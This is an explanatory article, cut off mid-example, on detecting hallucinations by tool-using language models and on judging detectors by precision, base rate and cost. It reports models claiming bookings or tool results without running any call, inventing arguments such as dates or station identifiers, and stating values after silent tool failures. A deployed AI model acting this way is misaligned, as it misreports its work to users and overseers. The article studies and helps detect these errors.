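# Choosing hallucination detectors for tool-using language models by precision and field of use

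## Tool-using language models and the errors a detector looks for

On its own, a large language model produces text and cannot look up today's air fares or charge a credit card. Tool calling, or function calling, connects the model to software that can. A developer describes a set of functions to the model, the model writes a structured request for one of them, and ordinary code runs the request and returns the result. These systems, usually called agents, now answer customers, query company databases and write software.

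Tool-using language models also fail in ways that a plain chatbot does not. They can request a function that does not exist, fill in a value that nobody gave, or report a result that no function returned. A hallucination detector is a procedure that scores a request or an answer for the risk of such errors, so that software can hold it back or a person can review it. Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucinated request, which affects how well their detectors appear to work.

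### One booking, step by step

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides tool calling into five steps. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call. The application runs the matching code, then sends the output back, and the model writes its answer or makes another call. Each entry in the tool list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the tool's arguments and their types.

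*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) gives the example of a flight booking. The user wants to travel from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027, but writes only "I want to fly to Sydney." The tool, `book_flight`, takes a departure city, a destination and a date. The model asks for the departure city, and the user answers "Melbourne". A careful assistant would then ask for the date, but suppose the model chooses one itself and calls `book_flight`. The application runs the call, the airline's system returns a confirmation, and the model tells the user that the booking went through. The user may now have a ticket for the wrong day, even though every step worked technically.

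Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that a model asked "What's the weather?" without a location might fill in New York. According to the guide, Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask, while Sonnet models may guess. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema, and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends it to prevent parameters that are not in the schema. Strict mode does not prevent the guessed date, though, because 2027-03-26 is a well-formed date. It might even make this problem slightly worse, because OpenAI's version makes developers mark every field as required. Unless the developer also allows an empty value, any valid call to `book_flight` must then contain a date.

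### Errors in the call

Suppose the application also offers `search_flights` and `cancel_booking`. The model can then go wrong before any tool has run in at least these ways:

| Call error | In the flight booking |
|---|---|
| Invented tool | The model calls `reserve_seat`, which is not on the list |
| Unsuitable tool | The user asks to book and the model calls `cancel_booking` |
| Wrong argument | The call has Sydney as the departure city, though the user said Melbourne |
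| Invented argument | The call contains a date that the user never gave |
| Missing argument | The call has no date at all |
| Needless call | The model repeats a search whose results it already has |
| Skipped tool | The model makes no call and reports a booking with a made-up confirmation number |

Much of this list comes from *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper at the ICML 2025 machine learning conference. The paper separates errors in selecting a tool (an unrelated or non-existent tool, or a pointless repeat of an earlier call) from errors in using it (a malformed call, or invented argument values). Simple rules can detect invalid formatting and missing parameters, but a person or a model has to read the conversation to decide whether a tool fits the task or whether an argument has any basis in the request. Xu and colleagues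 used GPT-4o for this, and its accuracy was 92.7% in a human check.

*ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can recognise if it can solve a task with the tools available. Its 700 hand-annotated test cases include tasks for which a necessary tool is absent or the available ones are too limited. GPT-4o scored 37.0 out of 100 and Gemini-1.5-Pro 45.3, mainly because they misjudged solvability. A later paper, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), adds another error, tool bypass, in which the model simulates a tool's output without invoking the tool.

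Some of these errors are now rare. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, Akash and Gupta found no invented tool names in 2,599 calls by five Anthropic models of the 4.x generation. The rate among the open Qwen3 models peaked at 1.87% of calls, in the 14-billion-parameter version, and was zero in the smallest and largest versions they tested. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found missing arguments in under 0.2% of their runs, even with small models.

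In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool and 250 that did not. The models skipped the tool in 11.8% to 28.5% of the tasks that needed one. In the tasks that needed none, 17 of the models called a tool less than 2% of the time, but the two Llama-3.1 models did so 78% and 98% of the time. The newest models tested were ones such as Grok-4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may well do better. Still, a deployer with a capable model probably gains little from looking for invented tool names, which a comparison with the tool list catches anyway, and more from looking for skipped calls and invented arguments.

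These rates depend on the whole system, not only on the model. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 agents and found that they reported tool results without executing any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this came from the software around the model, which accepted the final answer and dropped the tool call when a model wrote both in the same output.

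### Errors in the answer

Now suppose the user did give the date, the call was correct, and the airline's system returned a departure time of 07:15, a fare of 189 dollars and a note that the ticket is non-refundable. The user had asked for the time and the price. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, define four ways in which the answer can still go wrong:

- It contradicts the result, for example by giving the departure as 17:15.
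- It adds something unsupported, such as a free checked bag that the result does not mention.
- It omits something the user asked for, here the price.
- It claims an action that no available tool can perform. The model says it has texted the itinerary to the user, or offers to order a taxi, and the application has no tool for either.

Call errors and answer errors are worth separating because detecting them requires different evidence. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, makes the same distinction. Under its scheme, passing the wrong article number to a statute database is a call error, and reading a case date of 2018 as 2008 is a misuse of correct output.

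An error in a tool call's arguments often causes an error in the answer. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory analytics agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, that was asked about quality problems at a bonding station. The model invented a plausible identifier for the station, the database returned no rows for it, and the model reported excellent quality with no problems detected. A detector that only compares the answer with the tool result might miss this mistake, because it was in the argument and the result really was empty. Across 72 calls with free-text parameters, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

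Gurram measured how much one wrong argument in a tool call increases wrong final answers. He compared 1,085 pairs of runs on the same task and model, replacing a single argument in the first call of one run with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The first figure is high partly because the test set-up did not show the models the tools' parameter schemas. Since the runs were paired, though, the 22-point difference comes from the swapped argument.

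### Unsupported and false

In the guessed-date example, the model might happen to guess 26 March 2027, the day the user had in mind. Whether this guess is a hallucination depends on the standard.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh count an argument as ungrounded if the user never provided it, explicitly or implicitly, even when the value turns out to be right. Their test set-up tracks which details a simulated user has revealed, marking each with a 1 if revealed and a 0 if not. After the user answers "Melbourne", the departure city and destination are each marked 1 and the date is marked 0, so the set-up labels any call that contains a date "ungrounded".

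Healy and colleagues would label the same call correct, because a lucky guess still matches the reference call in the dataset. They count a call as hallucinated only if its function name or arguments differ from the reference.

In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) use another standard, designed for agents that write code. They count a call as hallucinated if any condition it presupposes, such as the existence of a file, is false in the current state of the environment. By this standard they found 9,595 hallucinated calls among 120,801, or 7.9%, most of them involving wrong file paths or missing Python modules. A check of this kind would accept any date with free seats, even if the model chose the date instead of the user.

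Conversely, a call can be grounded in the conversation but presuppose something false, as when the user asks for a 6 a.m. flight that does not exist and the model passes the request on faithfully. Researchers also disagree about formatting errors. When the user says "tomorrow" and the model copies that word into a field that needs a numerical date, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh attribute the error to a lack of skill and do not count it as a hallucination, while Xu and colleagues class malformed arguments as hallucinations.

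Two detectors can disagree about a call even when both work as designed, because they define hallucination differently. Comparing their published scores therefore partly compares their definitions. A broad definition has to count a call or statement as hallucinated if it is false or if the request, the tool list and the tool results do not support it. For bookings and payments, the stricter requirement of support seems right, because an agent that habitually guesses dates will eventually buy the wrong ticket. When a coding agent guesses a file path and finds the file, the guess does no harm, so checking the agent's calls against the environment is usually enough.

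### Where a detector can sit

Before execution, a detector has the conversation, the tool list and the proposed call. For the flight, a check matters most at this point because it can still stop the purchase. If the operator runs the model itself, the detector can also use the model's internals. Healy and colleagues give a small classifier the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the network computes for each piece of text. These come from the same pass that writes the call. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tool interfaces return the call without the hidden states, so their customers need other evidence. Shan and colleagues look up whether the files and modules in a call exist, which requires no internals and takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds.

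A detector in this position has no call to score when the model skips a tool. The customer's code also normally can't intercept calls to tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, because Anthropic runs the tool and returns the results directly.

After the tool returns, a detector can also check the result and catch an empty or damaged one before the model writes anything. Models handle silent failures badly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only unusable tool results. When the result carried an explicit error status, the model reported the failure honestly every time. When the status was "ok" and the requested value was blacked out, 45.3% of responses stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it. A check at this point can turn a silent failure into an explicit one, but it comes too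 late to prevent the error with the guessed date, because the airline has already been paid.

Just before the user reads the answer, the detector can compare the draft with the request and the tool result. It can then detect all four answer errors. It can also detect the simulated booking, because the log contains no executed call to support the claim. Again, only whoever runs the model can access its hidden states.

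A later audit can use the complete log and perhaps the known outcome, without time pressure, but it cannot help the user who got the wrong ticket. It also depends on what the operator stored. Gurram re-scored 33,583 logged runs, but for 12,673 of them only the final answer and the number of steps survived, so nobody could check the calls. Hidden states are also lost unless someone saved them.

### Counting alarms

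Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Healy and colleagues tested their classifier on calls that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, made to calculator-style tools for finance, health and shopping. Their rounded percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong call | 311 | 276 | 587 |
| Correct call | 51 | 1,773 | 1,824 |
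| Total | 362 | 2,049 | 2,411 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are real errors: 311 / 362, or 86%.
- Recall is the share of real errors that raise an alarm: 311 / 587, or 53%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of correct calls that raise an alarm: 51 / 1,824, or 2.8%.
- The base rate is the share of all calls that are wrong before any detection: 587 / 2,411, or 24%.

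Precision differs from the false-positive rate. Here 14% of the alarms are false, but fewer than 3% of the correct calls raise one. Precision also falls as errors get rarer, even if the detector stays the same, and few deployers will see errors in 24% of calls. Healy and colleagues describe setting aside a fifth of the data for testing, but the total of 2,411 calls equals the number they extracted per model for the whole study. Some of these calls may therefore have been used to train the classifier, in which case it would probably do worse on new ones.

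All of these measures except the base rate change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong call higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong calls score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct calls score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong call scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct call, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

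AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator has to run a detector at one threshold, where recall can be modest even when AUROC is high. The detector of Vijayvargiya and Lokesh reached an AUROC of 0.966 on calls by the small model Qwen3-4B, 35% of which had ungrounded arguments. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 38.7% of the calls with ungrounded arguments.

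## How precision, base rate and cost decide what an alarm is worth

A detector that did well in a published test can still produce mostly false alarms in use, even if it separates wrong calls from correct ones as well as it did in the test. This usually happens because the operator's agent makes fewer errors than the tested models did. A short formula gives the size of the effect. How much it matters depends on the consequences of a false alarm, and a precision of 12% is enough for some uses.

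### From base rate to precision

Take N tool calls, and write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Of these calls, bN are wrong, and the detector raises an alarm on a share R of them, which gives bRN true alarms. The other (1 − b)N calls are correct, and a share F of them raise an alarm too, which gives (1 − b)FN false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

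precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, tested a detector that reads the model's attention patterns on 1,000 finance calls by the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The model got 613 of them wrong. The detector caught 528 of these (R = 0.86) with a precision of 81.0%, which implies about 124 false alarms among the 387 correct calls (F = 0.32). On general calls, the same model was wrong only 21.7% of the time, and a good deployed agent presumably does better than that. With R and F unchanged, 1,000 calls would give:

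| Base rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 525 | 125 | 81% |
| 22% | 189 | 250 | 43% |
| 5% | 43 | 304 | 12% |

At a 5% base rate, a reviewer would have to check about eight alarms to find one real error.

Keeping R and F fixed assumes that the wrong and correct calls in deployment each resemble those in the test, and that only the mix differs. In practice R and F will probably shift somewhat. Noël warns that thresholds do not transfer between models or between substantially different tool schemas, and chose different attention features for the general calls. On those calls, the combination with the best AUROC caught 78.8% of the errors at 48.9% precision, not far from the 43% in the table.

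The formula is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a call is wrong by R / F, which is about 2.7 for this detector. At a 5% base rate, there are 19 correct calls for every wrong one, so R / F would have to be 19 for half of the alarms to be real. With R at 0.86, the false-positive rate F could be at most 4.5%. At a 1% base rate, F could be at most 0.9%.

When errors are rare, then, a low false-positive rate raises precision much more than a high recall does. The detector of Vijayvargiya and Lokesh caught only 38.7% of ungrounded calls at a false-positive rate of 1%, but with those rates its precision at a 5% base rate would be 67%. (The two detectors faced different models, data and definitions of an error, so this is not a ranking.)

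Researchers in computer security met the same problem in the 1990s. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that logs a million audit records a day. With two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, about 2 records in 100,000 come from an intrusion. A detector that catches every one of them still needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Precision falls to 58% if recall drops to 70%, but to about 2% if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000 instead.

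The fallacy in Axelsson's title is the common habit of ignoring the base rate. His example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Tool calls are a much easier case than audit logs because wrong calls seem to be thousands of times more common than intrusive records were in Axelsson's network. A detector with a false-positive rate of around 1% can therefore already be useful.

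### Base rates differ between models

The base rate depends on the model and its tasks, so replacing the model changes a detector's precision even if the detector stays the same. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran five open models with 8 billion parameters on the same 35,781 single-call tasks from Glaive, a public set of function-calling conversations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 28% of the calls wrong. Hermes-3, which its developers tuned for tool use from the same base model, got 5% wrong. If R and F were the same for both models, the detector from the table would have a precision of 51% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 12% on Hermes-3.

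About two thirds of the Llama errors were arguments of the wrong data type, which a simple schema check can find. Once such a check has removed them, about 11% of the remaining calls are wrong, and the same detector would have a precision of about 25% on the remaining calls. The schema check is still worth having, but an operator should measure the base rate after the simple checks have run, because a statistical detector placed behind them only receives the calls that pass.

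A larger model does not always make fewer errors. On Noël's finance calls, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters was wrong 17.4% of the time, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion was wrong 61.3% of the time. Formatting may explain part of this difference, since Yeats and colleagues found many type errors in the same Llama model's calls.

Recent frontier models also differ widely in how often they guess, at least on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, the testing firm's benchmark of factual knowledge. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. It was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

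These figures come from knowledge questions, not tool calls, so they don't belong in the precision formula for a booking agent. They are not base rates even for knowledge questions, because they leave out the questions the model answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. A similar calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 gives roughly 65% correct and 17% wrong, based on its overall score of 48, which is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 apparently knew more of the answers than Carbon but still gave more than three times as many wrong ones. The benchmark also leaves out questions that most models now answer correctly, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower. If models differ this much in how readily they guess a missing argument,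 an operator who switches models needs to measure the base rate again.

### When acting on an alarm pays

When a detector has low precision, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for security alarms. Which option is worse depends on the costs.

Write C_false for the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss for the loss that acting on a true alarm prevents. If precision is P, the average alarm saves P × C_miss and costs (1 − P) × C_false. Acting on alarms therefore pays only if

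P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. C_miss includes only the part of the loss from an error that the alarm prevents. If users notice only half of the wrong payments when the agent asks them to confirm, C_miss is half the cost of a wrong payment.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the usual source for this rule, gives each of the four possible outcomes (true alarm, false alarm, missed error, correct silence) its own cost and derives the threshold at which a prediction becomes worth acting on. Medical statisticians use the same rule to decide whom to treat. In the version given in *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011), a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds L / (L + P), where L is the harm from treating a healthy person and P here is the benefit from treating a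 sick one.

Suppose that an agent makes payments and that a wrong payment costs $40 to put right. In one version of the agent, an alarm prompts the user for a quick confirmation. If the payment was correct, this wastes perhaps 40 cents' worth of the user's time and patience, so the break-even precision is 0.40 / 40.40, or about 1%. In the other version, an alarm cancels the order. If the payment was correct, the shop loses a sale worth $20, and the break-even precision is 20 / 60, or 33%. With the detector from the first table, and assuming that users catch every wrong payment they have to confirm, the net gain per 1,000 payments is:

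| Base rate | Precision | Alarm asks for confirmation | Alarm cancels the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 81% | $20,950 | $18,500 |
| 22% | 43% | $7,460 | $2,560 |
| 5% | 12% | $1,598 | −$4,360 |

At a 5% base rate, the same alarms with the same precision save money in one version and lose a lot in the other. A cheaper response to an alarm can help more than a better detector. For cancelling orders to break even at this base rate, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 32% to about 9% without losing recall.

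Costs can also differ between tool calls. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a legitimate card payment loses $20 by annoying the customer and forgoes a gain of 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and approving one loses the full amount. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. It should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment that is 95% likely to be legitimate. An operator of a payment agent could likewise set a lower alarm threshold for larger amounts.

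Applying the rule to precision can mislead, because precision is an average over all alarms. Suppose the break-even precision is 33% and the detector raises 100 alarms. Of the 50 with the highest scores, 70% are real, and of the other 50, 20% are real. The overall precision of 45% is above break-even, but the operator would do better to raise the threshold and drop the lower 50, since their precision is below it. Elkan's rule avoids this problem because it applies to each call separately, with action justified only if the probability that the call is wrong exceeds the break-even value.

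That requires scores that are accurate probabilities at the deployment's base rate. Elkan also proved a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, under the same assumption that only the mix of cases changes. The formula divides the odds that a call is wrong by the odds of an error in the test data, then multiplies the result by the odds of an error in deployment. If a detector correctly rates a call as 80% likely to be wrong among finance calls, where the base rate is 61%, that call is only about 12% likely to be wrong at a base rate of 5%.

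### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may make dozens of calls to finish one task, and each correct call can trigger a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is F and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n correct calls is 1 − (1 − F)^n. At F = 1%, this is 18% for 20 calls and 63% for 100 calls. For the classifier of Healy and colleagues, which has a false-positive rate of 2.8%, the chance is 43% for 20 calls. For the detector in the payment example, it passes 50% at the second call.

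If each alarm ends the task, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per call makes 18% of otherwise flawless 20-call tasks fail. Keeping that share to 5% requires a rate of about 0.26%. If an alarm only prompts a confirmation, the detector with the 1% rate adds an average of one needless prompt every five tasks, which most users would probably tolerate.

False alarms are often not independent. A detector might raise one on every call to a tool that was absent from its training data. Fewer tasks than the formula predicts would then have false alarms, but the affected tasks would have several each. The average number of false alarms per task would stay the same.

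Real errors accumulate over a task in the same way. If 1% of calls are wrong, 18% of 20-call tasks contain at least one wrong call, and if 5% are wrong, 64% do. So the base rate per task can be many times the base rate per call, and an operator who mistakes a published per-call rate for a per-task rate, or the reverse, will badly misjudge precision.

### How summary measures can mislead

Papers often rank detectors by a single number, most commonly AUROC. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not show how many alarms will be false. It also averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false alarms to be practical.

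Yeats and colleagues ran 18 models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the models' hidden states. In their main analysis, which covers the 14 models that made the fewest errors, AUROC was mostly above 0.80. At a threshold that catches 90% of the errors, the false-positive rate averaged about 34% for models with 70 billion parameters and 50% to 60% for those with about 8 billion. The larger models got about 11% of the calls wrong, so about one in four of their alarms would be real. Noël's best AUROC, 0.900 on calls by the open model Mistral 7B, came with a precision of 60.5% at a base rate of 21%. At a base rate of 5%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 24%.

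Accuracy, the share of all calls that the detector classifies correctly, can depend heavily on the base rate and favor detectors that raise few alarms when errors are rare. At a base rate of 5%, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate, while the one from the payment example is 69% accurate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases and a classifier that has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. When the mix changes from 10 positive and 10 negative cases to 5 positive and 15 negative, the classifier's accuracy stays at 0.6, but its precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

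F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does account for false alarms, and falls from 0.6 to 0.43 in the same example. But it weights precision and recall equally, even when false alarms and missed hallucinations do different amounts of harm. A detector with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.64, and so does one with 50% precision and 90% recall. Per 1,000 calls at a 5% base rate, the first raises about 3 false alarms and the second 45.

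Class-weighted averages can be the most misleading of all. Weighted precision averages the share of alarms that are real and the share of calls without an alarm that are correct, weighted by how common wrong and correct calls are, respectively. In the payment example at a 5% base rate, 12% of the alarms are real and 99% of the calls without an alarm are correct, so weighted precision is about 95% even though 88% of the alarms are false.

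The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, is better suited to rare errors. But Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that random guessing scores the base rate, not 0.5. An area of 0.6 is therefore excellent if 5% of the calls are wrong and no better than guessing if 60% are. Yeats and colleagues divide the area by the base rate for this reason.

### Comparison with flagging everything

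A detector that flags every call has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the base rate. It needs no training and gives no information about which calls are hallucinated, so any real detector should beat it. The comparison is easy and changes how some published results look.

One attention feature caught 213 of the 217 wrong calls among Llama's 1,000 general calls, which is the main reason Noël describes single attention features as near-perfect detectors. Its precision was 23.6%, so it flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging 900 at random would have caught about 196 errors, and flagging all 1,000 would have caught all 217 at a precision of 21.7%. The feature's AUROC was 0.541, close to guessing. It had some value, because the hundred or so calls it didn't flag contained only 4 errors, but a reviewer would still have to check the other 900.

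On the finance calls, another single feature caught 95.8% of the errors at a precision of 64.4%. Flagging every call would have been almost as precise, because 61.3% of these calls were wrong. The detector with 81.0% precision flagged about 650 calls and caught 528 errors, while a random choice of 650 would have caught about 400. The difference looks small in F1, which is 0.83 for this detector and 0.76 for flagging everything.

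Flagging everything can also be the best policy if false alarms do little enough harm. Rousson and Zumbrunn compared a prediction model with treating everyone and treating no one, across a range of break-even values. They used data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model with six variables, including age and blood pressure, was better than both simple policies only for break-even values between about 15% and 50%. Below that range, treating everyone was about as good as using the model, and above it, treating no one was. They then instead fixed the cutoff at the value that maximised recall minus the false-positive rate, which is a common choice. With that cutoff, the model soon did worse than one of the simple policies as the break-even value moved away from it.

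The payment agent that asks for confirmation is one such case. At a 5% base rate, the detector gained $1,598 per 1,000 payments. Asking the user to confirm every payment would save $2,000 by catching all 50 errors and waste $380 on 950 needless prompts, for a gain of $1,620. The detector gains slightly less because 7 of the 653 payments it lets through are errors, and that share of 1.1% is above the break-even value of 1.0%. A detector is only worth using if the share of errors is above the break-even value among the calls it flags and below it among the calls it lets through. If a needless prompt cost $1 instead of 40 cents, the break-even value would be 2.4%, and the detector would gain $1,416, compared with $1,050 for confirming everything. The cost per prompt could well rise if the agent asked about every payment, because users would soon stop reading the prompts.

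## Rule checks, token probabilities, repeated sampling and model judges

The evidence a detector uses largely determines whether it does better than flagging every call. Ordinary code can compare a call with the tool list, the conversation and the execution log. The model's token probabilities, or repeated samples of the same call, indicate the model's confidence. A second language model can read the whole exchange and judge the call. None of these detectors requires training on the model's hidden states. They miss different errors, so an operator may want more than one.

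### Rule checks

Rule checks differ in what the code compares the call with. In the flight booking, they would work like this:

| Check | Compares the call with | Catches | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The tool list and argument types | A call to `reserve_seat`, or one with no date | Any well-formed date |
| Provenance | The conversation and earlier results | A date that nobody gave | Sydney as the departure city, because the user did mention Sydney |
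| Environment | The current files or records | A flight that does not exist | A real flight on the wrong day |
| Log | The calls that the software ran | A booking that the model only claims to have made | A real booking with the wrong details |

*Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for models with long tool lists, uses a typical schema check. The function name must be on the list, all required arguments must be present, every argument name must match a defined one, and each value must have the declared type. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tool calls, also enforces numerical limits, lists of permitted values and text patterns.

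An alarm from a schema check is almost always a real violation of the schema. The main exception is when the schema itself is wrong or out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends linking each tool to a version and a hash of its schema, so that any change prompts a new review. But no schema check can detect a wrong value of the right type. Yeats and colleagues say that traditional checks struggle to find these errors and unnecessary tool calls.

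A provenance check can find some of them by searching the user's messages and earlier tool results for each argument's value. It finds "Melbourne" and "Sydney" but not 26 March 2027, so it raises an alarm. A literal search raises false alarms for values that the model has legitimately derived, such as a date worked out from "next Friday" or the airport code SYD. Precision is therefore probably highest for values that a model should only copy, such as order numbers and email addresses. A traceable value can still be wrong for the task. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of an email that contains customer data from a different task.

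The most detailed test results for environment checks come from the coding-agent detector of Shan and colleagues, and no other method here has results as detailed. In one case, an agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool reads the second argument as a file name, and no file called "100" existed. When the detector cannot tell whether a condition holds, it lets the call pass.

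The detector was tested on 2,508 calls from failed runs of four coding agents, and 56% of the calls were hallucinated. It had a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 72.2%. It missed 390 hallucinated calls, about three quarters of them because it failed to extract the relevant code, command or file. Most of the 64 false alarms came from files the agents created while running, text that only looked like a path, and temporary conditions that the reconstructed workspace lacked.

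At the 7.9% base rate that Shan and colleagues found in ordinary runs, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of only 52%. That estimate is probably too low, because they selected the test calls by searching for signs of failure. Even the correct calls in the test looked suspicious, so ordinary correct calls should raise fewer false alarms.

Log checks catch calls that the model claims to have made but never did. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model does not have. If an answer cites a call without a valid receipt, the call did not happen. Basu inserted errors into 1,200 answers and left 600 correct. The system caught 94.2% of the invented calls and 91% of errors across all six types. It also flagged 4% of the correct answers and added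 about 12 milliseconds per answer.

At those overall rates, precision would be about 54% if 5% of answers had errors. Looking up a receipt is rarely ambiguous, so the false alarms presumably come from interpreting the model's prose. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses code to check whether a tool ran and with which arguments, and sends only claims that need interpretation to a further checker. Checking the log won't catch bad data returned by a tool. It also won't catch the model's failure to call a tool it never mentioned, unless a rule requires that tool for the task.

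### Token probabilities

A language model writes a call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible token a probability. Suppose the call has T tokens. Write p_t(v) for the probability of token v at position t, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and y_t for the token that the model actually wrote. Then:

- mean log-probability = (1/T) × Σ_t log p_t(y_t)
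- perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)
- token entropy at position t: H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) × log p_t(v)

Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token in the call a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. It ranks calls in the same order as mean log-probability, so the two are the same detector on different scales. Entropy, which detectors usually average over the tokens of the call, can rank calls differently because it also depends on how the model spread the remaining probability over tokens it did not write.

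Averaging log-probabilities across a call can hide the one token that matters. Suppose the model is certain of every token in a 30-token call except one in the date, which had a probability of 0.5. The perplexity is 1.023, and it would be only 1.007 in a 100-token call with one such token. The sum of the negative log-probabilities is 0.69 in both cases.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, using eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. On a mixture of tasks that needed one call or several, the sum had a mean AUROC of 0.76 and the average 0.71. Counting only the tokens that carry a decision, such as argument values, and leaving out those that the syntax dictates barely changed AUROC but made the scores more accurate as probabilities.

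An AUROC in this range is useful but modest. On the tasks with several tools and several calls, the models were right 79% of the time. When Ye and colleagues withheld the 30% of outputs with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest was 86%. It follows that about 11 of every 30 withheld outputs were wrong (a precision of about 37%) and that the detector caught roughly half of the errors.

Results vary a lot between models. Yeats and colleagues found that perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.62 in models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 in those with 70 billion. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on multi-step office, banking and travel tasks. Without an attack, entropy and mean log-probability both had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80.

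Token probabilities require almost no extra compute, because the model calculates them anyway. But Ye and colleagues point out that providers of frontier models tend not to disclose them. Token probabilities also don't exist for a call that the model failed to make. Bhandari and Lingthep had to exclude 311 such errors, out of 4,147 steps, from their comparison.

### Agreement among repeated samples

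Sampling the same call several times works without access to probabilities. Bhandari and Lingthep generate four outputs for each step, one with the model's most likely tokens and three with some randomness. They reduce each output to a signature consisting of the function names and arguments, with the arguments in a fixed order. An output without a call gets a signature of its own. The score is:

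agreement = outputs with the most common signature / all outputs

Suppose the model has to book the flight without knowing the date, and the four outputs are:

| Sample | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | `book_flight(from="Melbourne", to="Sydney", date="2027-03-26")` |
| 2 | `book_flight(date="2027-03-26", from="Melbourne", to="Sydney")` |
| 3 | `book_flight(from="Melbourne", to="Sydney", date="2027-03-27")` |
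| 4 | No call; the model asks for the date |

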